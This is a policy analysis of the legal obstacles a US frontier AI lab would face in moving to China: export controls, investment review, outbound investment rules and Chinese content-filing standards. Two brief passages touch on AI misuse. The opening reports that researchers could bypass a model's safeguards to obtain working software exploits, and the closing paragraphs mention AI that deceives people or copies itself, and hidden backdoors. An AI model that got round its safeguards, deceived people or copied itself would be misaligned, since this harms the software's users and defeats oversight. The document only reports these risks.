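The government used such a letter against a frontier lab in June 2026. According to press reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. Without those safeguards, users could get the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them.

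On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

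Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was § 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations. That section allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

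Neither was an obvious fit. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the first choice odd, because the regulation concerns specific countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. They all faced the same licence requirement, whatever their occupation. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the government feared.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, and that the models' outputs were informational materials, which the law behind most US sanctions protects from government restriction. Such suits are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the statute usually used to challenge federal agencies.

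Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and the partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the model in Legion's lawsuit.

Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), ending 18 days of restrictions, and Anthropic restored Fable 5. Because the withdrawal came a week after Legion sued, the court may never rule on whether the order was lawful.

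For a lab considering relocating, the speed of the order matters more than its outcome. The government went from a private letter to a worldwide shutdown without a public rule or a vote, and a company with good legal arguments complied before contesting the order. The order was also hard to maintain because it cut off Americans as well as foreigners. An order that stopped one company from sending one file to Shanghai would inconvenience nobody else, so officials would feel much less pressure to lift it.

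### Why access is a harder case than weights

The June order depended on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export. Under the regulations, exporting includes sending or taking something out of the United States, and also releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a lab shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to China.

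Someone who uses a chatbot gets answers but never sees the weights, architecture or code, and so receives very little technology of this kind. BIS had told companies for years that they could let foreigners use cloud software if they did not hand over the technology behind it. It issued three opinions on remote access to such software, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

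The Commerce Department's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. This can give the competitor some of what the other model's weights contain. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs distill its models.

The Harvard essay compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers write, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

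Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, treating a model's individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information necessary to develop a regulated item. This could apply to a model that gave someone instructions for building a controlled device. It fits the June order less well, because Lutnick restricted whole models and did not identify which regulated items concerned him.

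Sending weights abroad raises few of these problems. A lab that uploads them to a server in Shanghai has plainly sent them out of the United States, so the government would not need the deemed-export theory or an argument about distillation. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and Anthropic might have argued that Fable was exempt because it was already widely available. A lab could hardly make that argument about weights it had kept secret.

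Using § 744.22 would also make more sense, because China is one of the countries it names and officials could argue that weights on a server there might reach Chinese military intelligence whatever the lab intended. Officials would still have to defend their claim that the risk was unacceptable, and the lab could still argue that weights are not "technology" as the regulations define it. But a court that rejected the June order could consistently uphold one against transferring weights.

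### Source code and staff know-how

Export rules treat the code that a lab uses to train and run its models much as they treat its weights. Sending the code to Shanghai is an export, and showing it to a Chinese employee in California can be a deemed export. Either needs a licence only if the rules require one for sending that code to China, and no entry on the control list clearly covers ordinary training code. Software and technology associated with advanced chips do have their own entries. A lab that designs its own chips, as Google does, would probably need a licence to take the designs to China and would face much the same resistance as if it tried to export the chips.

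The government could send an is-informed letter for training code too. Its legal position would be stronger than in the June case, since source code is one of the two things the deemed-export rule names. But it would have more trouble deciding which code the letter should cover, because a lab changes its code every day and much of it resembles code that other companies have published.

Know-how is even harder to control. An American researcher can resign, move to Shanghai and take a job without an export licence. The regulations cover intangible technology, so a conversation can be an export, but only if what the researcher says is controlled. A general sense of which training methods work and which waste a month of computing is mostly not controlled.

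Trade-secret law limits what an employee may take from an employer. It would do little to stop a lab from taking its secrets to China, because the lab owns them.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at certain factories in China, and some American employees stopped work there as a result. The rule concerns chip manufacturing, not AI training, but it is a precedent for the government restricting what Americans do for a foreign company even when they take nothing with them.

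### What happens if the government does nothing

The lab needs a licence for chips in China and for large amounts of computing in third countries, so it can't go ahead if officials do nothing. It can take weights and code to China unless the government acts first to stop it.

| What the lab wants | If the government does nothing | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips in China | The lab cannot lawfully bring or buy them | BIS grants a licence |
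| More than 757 H100s' worth of computing in third countries | Data centers cannot lawfully provide it | BIS grants a licence, or a court rejects the rule |
| Its existing chips in the United States | The lab can use them from Shanghai | BIS extends the rule, on doubtful authority |
| Its closed weights in China | The lab can probably send them | BIS sends a letter or lists them again before the transfer |
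| Its training code in China | The lab can probably send most of it | The same, though the code is harder to define |
| Its researchers in China | They can leave | BIS restricts the work that Americans may do there |

Even the barriers in the first two rows are regulations rather than acts of Congress, so a president who wanted the lab to leave could have BIS remove them. They still count as standing law because someone would have to decide to remove them and defend that decision.

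The government would usually have enough time to protect the weights if the lab moved openly. Moving a headquarters to Shanghai takes months of work by directors, lawyers and investors, any of whom might reveal the plan, and the June letter shows how quickly Commerce can respond once it is alarmed. The danger is that the lab copies its weights to China before announcing the move. A letter could then stop it from sending newer models but could not recover the weights already sent.

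BIS could remove that risk by listing closed weights again. Mayer Brown suggests a possible template, ECCN 0Y521, which is a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The firm proposes it for AI models of concern in general, rather than for a relocation. Listing the weights would mainly burden labs in the US, because under the deemed-export rule, a lab would usually also need a licence to let a Chinese citizen on a work visa handle them in San Francisco. BIS could write an exception for existing staff, much as Lutnick did for Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks into the June order.

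## Whether investors and the US government would allow a move

Export controls apply to what a lab takes with it, and separate laws govern whether it could become a Chinese company. A lab could sell itself to a Chinese buyer, shift its work to a new subsidiary or joint venture in China, or replace its American parent company with a Chinese one that has the same shareholders. The government has a long-established procedure for stopping such a sale. The other two routes mostly fall outside that procedure, but newer rules on what Americans may invest in abroad apply to them.

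### Selling the lab to a Chinese buyer

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national-security risk. According to a Treasury notice on GovInfo, it reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. It also reviews smaller investments that bring inside information or a say in decisions, if the business deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A Chinese company that bought a tenth of a frontier lab and took a board seat could therefore face a review.

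The review of a full sale would go like this:

1. The buyer and the lab notify the committee. Some purchases of companies with export-controlled technology require this, as do some purchases by state-backed buyers. The committee can also open a review of a deal that nobody reported.
2. The committee has 45 days to review the deal, and the intelligence agencies assess the threat that the buyer poses.
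3. If doubts remain, the committee investigates for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It can stop the parties from closing in the meantime, and it can negotiate conditions.
4. If no conditions would remove the risk, the committee refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

The president can forbid the sale, or order the buyer to divest if the deal has already closed. In 2017 Donald Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company. In July 2025 he ordered the Chinese company Suirui to divest Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video-display equipment that it had bought five years earlier. Courts do not review the president's decision on its merits, though a 2014 ruling entitles companies to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Since a president has ordered a Chinese buyer to divest even a video-display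 company, the sale of a frontier lab to one would have little chance of being allowed.

A buyer could not avoid the review by purchasing the lab's assets instead of the company. The CFIUS regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include an example in which a foreign company buys the assets that make up an American business, intending to use them to set up abroad. That deal is still subject to review. A buyer that took only a copy of the software, without staff or customer lists, would have a better argument that it had not bought a business. That transaction would fall under export controls.

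### Moves without a foreign buyer

CFIUS has jurisdiction only when a foreigner is acquiring something. If an American lab leases an office in Shanghai, hires engineers and begins training models there, the committee has nothing to review, because no foreigner has acquired any part of an American business. The same is generally true if the lab contributes money and know-how to a joint venture in China. The committee would have jurisdiction if the lab contributed its American business and the Chinese partner could control that business.

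It is less clear that CFIUS would stop a reincorporation. A new parent company in Shanghai would look like a foreign buyer because it would own the American lab. But under the CFIUS regulations, a company organized abroad is not a foreign entity if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. A lab whose shareholders were 60 percent American could argue that its Shanghai parent was not foreign for this purpose. The committee could reply that the structure was a device to evade review, or that a foreign national controlled the company despite its American shareholders. The lab would still have a serious argument, so CFIUS would stop a sale but might not stop a move to China by either of the other two routes.

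### The outbound investment rules

The gap in CFIUS is one reason Congress and the Biden administration spent years on rules for American investment abroad. The resulting rule, 31 C.F.R. part 850, has been in force since 2 January 2025 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, 2024). It forbids Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires them to report others within 30 days. The rule treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

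For AI, the rule depends partly on purpose, with military and mass-surveillance systems forbidden at any size, and partly on how much computing went into training:

| Computing used to train the AI system | American investment in the Chinese developer |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations, if not prohibited | Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury |

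The main threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. Under the earlier assumptions, a lab training on 200,000 H100 chips would pass it in about 35 hours, so no frontier lab could stay below it while doing its normal work.

The lab also could not stay under the threshold by training its models at home and only finishing them in China. The rule applies to a company that "develops" such a system, which includes substantively modifying someone else's model, such as by removing its safeguards. A Shanghai office that only sold access to a finished model would probably not count as developing it, so the rule allows a sales branch but not a research lab.

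An American company may not acquire, lease or develop property or operations in China if it knows or plans that this will result in a Chinese company doing prohibited work. Treasury judges plans by evidence such as business plans, correspondence with the foreign government and presentations to investors. A lab could therefore break the rule by signing a lease in Shanghai, before training any models. It could not have an Irish subsidiary sign instead, because an American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from doing what it may not do itself.

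The same prohibition covers joint ventures with a Chinese partner wherever they are located, so basing one in Singapore would not avoid it. Treasury does not ordinarily treat a licence or a sale of services as a joint venture, however. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) confirms that licensing and consulting contracts fall outside the program unless the parties use them to evade it. A lab could therefore, in principle, license its technology to a Chinese company without taking shares in return. This is the widest gap in the investment rules, but a lab that used it to gain a Chinese customer would still be in San Francisco and subject to the same safety laws.

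Treasury does not review investments one by one, so a lab could not apply for ordinary clearance. It would have to decide for itself whether the move was legal. If it was wrong, the maximum civil penalty would be the greater of twice the transaction's value or $368,136 (the figure when the rule was published, before inflation adjustments). For a $10 billion investment in a Shanghai subsidiary, the maximum would be $20 billion, or 20,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. Treasury can also force the investor to sell and refer criminal cases to the Justice Department. The lab could get permission only through an exemption, which requires the Treasury secretary to find that the investment is in the national interest.

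### Americans who own shares in a lab that moves

The outbound rule's definition of a Chinese company, which is the one that matters for reincorporation, is much stricter than the one CFIUS uses. A company is Chinese under the rule if its headquarters, principal place of business or registration is in China, whoever owns it. A Shanghai parent wholly owned by Californians would count. The rule's wording would also cover the parent's San Francisco subsidiary, because a Chinese company would own at least half of it. Americans would therefore be barred from investing in any part of the lab, even if the parent moved only on paper and every engineer stayed in California.

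The effect on existing shareholders depends on what they hold and how the lab carries out the move. In a typical reincorporation, they exchange their old shares for shares in the new parent.

| What an American investor or employee wants to do | Treatment under part 850 |
|---|---|
| Exchange shares in the American lab for shares in a new Chinese parent | Prohibited, as an acquisition of shares in a Chinese developer |
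| Go on holding the same shares, if the company changes its registration without an exchange | Not clearly covered, because the rule lists acquisitions and does not list holding |
| Invest new money before the company is listed | Prohibited |
| Convert a note or option acquired before 2 January 2025 into shares | Allowed |
| Convert a note or option acquired on or after that date | Prohibited |
| Receive shares or options as pay, and exercise the options | Allowed |
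| Buy ordinary shares once they trade on a stock exchange | Allowed, if they carry no special rights |

The lab's best option is the one in the second row, but it would be hard to carry out. Hong Kong has let foreign companies transfer their registration there since May 2025. Mainland China has no general procedure for this, so a lab moving to Shanghai would probably need to set up a new company and arrange an exchange of shares.

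Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, largely through notes that convert into shares. Some of the notes have already converted. If Anthropic became a Chinese company, the conversion rule would bar Amazon from converting any notes from 2025 or later that it still held.

The rule applies to US citizens wherever they live, and bars them from directing a foreign company to make an investment that would be illegal for an American. An American chief executive in Shanghai could break it by approving a new Chinese research center, and would find it hard to run the company while recusing themselves from every such decision. Ordinary staff are safe, because Treasury's guidance allows Americans to work for a company that receives forbidden investment. The guidance gives the example of an accountant who helps prepare a deal but has no power to approve it.

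The exception for traded shares is a real weakness, because American funds could buy the lab's shares once it had listed on any exchange. *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* explains that Treasury widened the exception in December 2025. Americans may now also buy newly issued shares of a company that is already listed, if the shares are of the same class as those already trading. A relocated lab that survived long enough to list could therefore raise American money again. Until then it would need other funding, and frontier labs spend billions of dollars a year.

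### What the COINS Act changes

Part 850 began as an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress gave the program a basis in statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act directs Treasury to write new regulations by 13 March 2027, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the existing rule stays in force until then. The Act does not itself prohibit any investment.

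For a lab considering a move, the most important change is probably to the rules' legal basis. During the original rulemaking, one commenter argued that Treasury was regulating access to expertise and professional networks, which the emergency-powers law behind the order protects as information. Treasury replied that it regulated transactions, and that giving someone access to expertise was not a transaction. A lab could have made the commenter's argument in court, but the argument would be weaker against rules that Congress had specifically ordered.

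The Act also widens the definition of a Chinese company to include any foreign company "subject to the direction or control" of one. At present the usual test is 50 percent ownership. Covington, another law firm, gives the example of a semiconductor company that is 15 percent Chinese-owned and has a Chinese investor on its board. The current rule normally doesn't cover such a company, but the new one might. This would make it harder for a lab to become Chinese in stages through a company in a third country. The Act also lets Treasury add new types of transaction to those it covers. These could include licensing, because the Act's exception for ordinary contracts does not extend to contracts that transfer technology.

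Covington notes that neither the rule nor the Act makes clear when a company's investment in its own Chinese operations is covered. HSF Kramer finds that the Act has no equivalent of the rule on foreign subsidiaries controlled by Americans, but expects the regulations to fill the gap. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026), however, treats those subsidiaries as covered. The uncertainty is greatest for companies that already had AI work in China, because the current rule exempts investment that maintains operations begun before 2 January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so neither could easily claim that a new research center there maintains existing operations.

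The Act lapses after seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). A lab could wait for it to lapse, but Congress might renew it, and a lab in a hurry to escape a safety rule is unlikely to wait that long.

### Who inside the company would have to agree

Even if a move were legal, the lab's directors and shareholders would have to approve it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, which normally need a vote of the board and of a majority of the voting shares to change their legal home.

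Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, though later funding rounds have changed the ownership shares. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI assured California's attorney general that it would stay in the state. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and at Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. Both the foundation and the trust exist to hold the company to a public mission that includes safety, so a chief executive who wanted to move to China to avoid safety rules would have to persuade people responsible for safety.

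The big investors have a different reason to refuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and none would want to explain to those customers why it owned part of a Chinese AI lab.

Some of the labs' largest investors also supply their computing. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and less than a week later it announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud in November 2025, and has a contract with Google for up to a million of its AI chips. The contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a supplier could cancel if the lab became a Chinese company. Current export law would let a Shanghai company keep using chips inside the United States, but a supplier under pressure from Washington might cut off access before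 the law changed.

A lab that moved to China could list in New York, as other Chinese companies do, but its listing would be precarious. US law bans trading in a company's shares if American inspectors cannot check its auditor for two years in a row, and those inspections depend on Beijing's cooperation. Americans also may not buy shares in companies that Treasury lists as linked to China's military or surveillance industry, and the COINS Act requires them to sell any they already own.

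The lab could also lose its American customers. The Commerce Department can ban technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The earlier example, in which a relocated lab kept its customers in California, holds only if Washington allows those sales. The move would not save tax either if the old shareholders still owned 80 percent or more of the new Chinese parent. US tax law would generally still treat the parent as an American company, unless it already had substantial business in China.

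Federal contracts give labs only a small financial reason to stay in the US. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and it cannot get one while under foreign ownership, control or influence unless the government accepts a plan to neutralize that influence. The government is very unlikely to accept such a plan for a lab with a parent company in Shanghai. But the contracts the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, losing the whole amount in one year would cost 2 percent of its sales. A lab could operate without that revenue, and Anthropic soon had to consider doing so.

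### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign companies. Because of the designation, other companies that worked for the military might have to drop Anthropic too. Anthropic executives told a court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

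This dispute was a good test of whether conflict with the government could drive a lab abroad. Anthropic sued the government in San Francisco and Washington. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, and in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Anthropic did not move its headquarters. It responded similarly in June, when it complied with the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and negotiated to have the order withdrawn.

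The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that British officials were preparing proposals to attract Anthropic, including a bigger London office and a second stock-market listing there. The proposals would have expanded the company's presence in Britain but left it American. No comparable offer from China is publicly known, and Anthropic would probably have refused one, since it had stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. During the dispute, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the several hundred million dollars it had given up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party as evidence of its commitment to American security.

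This is only one case, and Anthropic is more hostile to Beijing than most technology companies. The dispute was also about how the military could use Anthropic's models, and a safety rule might provoke a different response. Still, it is the most severe public break so far between Washington and a frontier lab, and the foreign interest it attracted came from an ally.

### Which ties would have to break

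These ties can weaken. Anthropic lost the government's favor within weeks, and investors in Japan and the Gulf states have put large sums into American labs. A lab with fewer American contracts and more foreign money might seem freer to move.

The foreign money would help less than it appears to. If Americans still own most of the lab, it can argue that its new Shanghai parent is beyond CFIUS's reach, but the outbound rule forbids those Americans from taking shares in the parent. If foreign owners replace them first, the outbound rule would restrict fewer of the lab's owners. But CFIUS could review each of those purchases, and a Shanghai parent with mostly foreign shareholders is plainly a foreign entity, so the lab would then need clearance to put its American business under that parent.

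So even if a lab lost its federal contracts or its American investors, it would still need the US government's permission to move to China. Either the president would have to let a sale through or the Treasury secretary would have to exempt the investment, and BIS would also have to license the chips. A lab on bad terms with Washington would be badly placed to ask for any of this. A lab on good terms could ask for something simpler, since a president willing to approve its move to Shanghai for the sake of lighter regulation could instead press Congress to override the state laws it disliked, or veto a new federal law.

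The most likely way for that to change is a broad thaw between the United States and China, in which Washington relaxes its investment and chip rules for reasons unrelated to any one lab. Trump's decision to allow some H200 chip sales shows that such rules can loosen quickly. A thaw would remove the US restrictions, but the lab would still have to satisfy the Chinese authorities.

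## What China would require of a relocated lab

China's requirements would depend mainly on whether the lab sells to the Chinese public. A lab that opens a chatbot to users in China has to pass several checks before launch, including a test of the chatbot's answers to political questions, which has no US equivalent. A lab that only does research in China and sells abroad avoids most of those checks. In either case, the government can stop the lab's founders from leaving the country. In 2026 it also undid the sale of an AI company that had already moved its headquarters abroad.

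### Licences and foreign ownership

Suppose the San Francisco lab from the earlier examples has moved its headquarters to Shanghai with every American permission it needs and wants to offer its chatbot to the Chinese public.

A relocated lab would need a Chinese business licence, which is routine, and then a telecom licence, which is harder to get. China treats a paid online information service as a "value-added" telecom service, and its rules cap foreign ownership of most such services at 50 percent. The rules also bar foreign investors from online news, online publishing and most online video.

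China's cap on foreign ownership is based on who owns the shares, so registering the parent company in Shanghai would not exempt the lab. The 60 percent American ownership that might keep the lab outside CFIUS's jurisdiction would exceed China's cap.

A lab could get around the cap on foreign ownership in two ways. Since April 2024, a pilot program has lifted the cap for some services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, and a lab in one of those areas might qualify. However, the pilot keeps news, publishing and video closed to foreign investors, and officials would have to decide whether a chatbot that writes articles and makes videos falls into those categories. The older method is for Chinese citizens to own the company that holds the licence, while contracts pass its profits to foreign investors. Alibaba and Tencent raised foreign money this way. A lab that copied them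 would not legally own its Chinese licence and would depend on Chinese courts to enforce the contracts.

### The filings

The remaining steps go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They come from a series of separate rules, which Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, trace from 2022 to 2026. For a chatbot, the order is roughly this:

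1. **Algorithm filing.** The CAC issued its rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. A company must register any algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended this duty to services that generate text, voices or images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them. The deadline is ten working days after launch, so this filing need not delay anything.
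2. **Security assessment.** The company assesses the risks of its service and gives the authorities a report. This duty goes back to a 2018 rule on online services that can influence public opinion. For a chatbot, the assessment includes the content test described below.
3. **Generative AI filing.** This is the step that can hold up a launch. It comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other regulators issued on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The lab submits its documents to the local branch of the CAC. Although the Chinese term means "filing", it works like an approval, because the lab cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it.
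4. **Labelling.** Since September 2025 providers have had to mark AI-generated content, both with a label that users can see and with information hidden in the file.
5. **Continuing duties.** After launch the lab must monitor what users type, handle complaints, and suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material. It must also repeat its safety assessment after any important update to the model.

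The newest rules, which took effect in July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human operator to take over when a user spoke of suicide. The rules might not cover a general-purpose assistant, but they probably would apply to a lab that let users build their own characters.

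The CAC enforces its rules, at least through mass campaigns. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of one campaign the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The bulletin also reports that China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, wants to speed up work on a general AI law. A lab that moved to escape American legislation might therefore face a similar law in China.

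### The content test

The 2023 measures leave the details of the test to technical standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in May 2026. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that ignored it could expect trouble with its application. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which would be competitors of a relocated US lab, helped draft it.

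The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting violence | 50 |
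| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

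For the test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to grade and at least 1,000 for software to grade. In each case, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls these answers "correct," though an answer passes as long as it contains nothing forbidden.

The standard also tests for excessive refusal, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5 percent of those drawn from the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

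A lab also could not pass by adding a filter to its existing model, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. The lab would have to train a Chinese version that gives acceptable answers without a filter. That is manageable, since fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model.

### Screening the training data

The training data would be harder to bring into compliance, because the standard applies to everything the model was trained on. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, the company must sample it and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That phrase covers the first four groups of risks in the table. The company must sample again after collection, then filter all the data before training.

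Reviewers must check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of those items must be clean. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that portion must be clean. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that would mean scanning at least 1.5 trillion.

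American labs train largely on text collected from the open web, including foreign newspapers, human rights reports and forum posts about Chinese politics. The standard allows foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, if the company combines it reasonably with Chinese data. The standard also requires consent or another legal basis for using personal information, which few labs could show for every name and email address in a web crawl.

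If officials applied all these requirements strictly, the lab could not file its existing model. It would have to train a new one, and it would have trouble getting the chips to do that in China. The CSET translation's editors doubt that the tougher requirements are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models. A sensible lab would not rely on lax enforcement when planning a move, since the CAC could hold a newcomer to rules that it overlooks for domestic companies.

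### How many have passed, and how long it takes

Dozens of generative AI services complete China's national filing each month, so the requirement does not amount to a ban. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports that 748 services had completed the filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them during that year. Another 435 applications had gone through a simpler local registration for products that run on a model someone else has already filed. *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) recorded 48 more completed national filings in January and February 2026, bringing the total to about 796.

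Approval was slow at first. Sheehan says that some companies waited several months for a decision after the 2023 rules took effect, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that its first attempt had failed without a clear explanation and that the whole process took months. Waits may well be shorter now that regulators and companies have more practice, but the public lists include only services that passed, so they do not show how long applicants waited or how many failed.

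Foreign companies have much less experience with CAC clearance. On 15 July 2026 the CAC cleared seven AI services for smartphones, including Apple's and Samsung's. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) says these were the first models made for phones that the regulator had cleared. Apple had introduced Apple Intelligence elsewhere in 2024.

In China, however, Apple's service uses Alibaba's Qwen model instead of an American one. Alibaba confirmed this, and an unnamed source told Reuters that Baidu's model would contribute too, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* notes that Apple had rebuilt the system on Google's Gemini models outside China. Samsung seems to be doing something similar, because Merits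 & Tree lists a plan to put a model from the Chinese company ModelBest on several of Samsung's best phones.

TC260, the committee that writes these standards, told companies building on someone else's model to use one that had been filed in China (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). That instruction helps explain Apple's choice, although the 2025 standard does not repeat it.

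Approval did not lead to an immediate launch either. Tate reported on 14 October that Apple still had not rolled out the system in mainland China (*Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, 2026). In late October, Apple announced that a test version of its phone software, due on 4 November, would turn on some of the features there.

Foreign companies can get a service approved in China, but there is no publicly known filing of a model trained by an American frontier lab, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have not tried to sell there. A relocated lab would probably be the first to apply. Apple's case suggests that the easiest way to get approval would be to use a Chinese competitor's model, which would defeat the purpose of moving.

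### Chinese and American duties compared

Sheehan considers the Chinese requirements far more burdensome than the voluntary 30-day testing in Trump's executive order of June 2026. An earlier draft had a 90-day testing period, but Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

| | SB 53 (California) | June 2026 executive order | Chinese rules for a public chatbot |
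|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of the largest models | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Any provider whose service could influence public opinion |
| Before or after release | A published report at release, and incident reports afterwards | Before | Both |
| What is tested | Catastrophic risks, by the lab under its own framework | Mainly cybersecurity risks, by the government | Political and other content, training data and security |
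| Who can block release | Nobody | Nobody | The CAC |

China is clearly stricter in three of the four rows. The exception is the third row, where the two countries test for different things.

The Chinese standard is mainly about what a chatbot says in public, while SB 53 is about mass deaths and enormous damage. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), which summarizes the Chinese standards, concludes that they reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The 2025 standard includes ordinary security work, such as checking models for hidden backdoors. But its question bank has no category for helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, although some such answers would fall under terrorism or national security.

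The 2024 document came closer to American concerns. It told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for uses such as writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits that passage.

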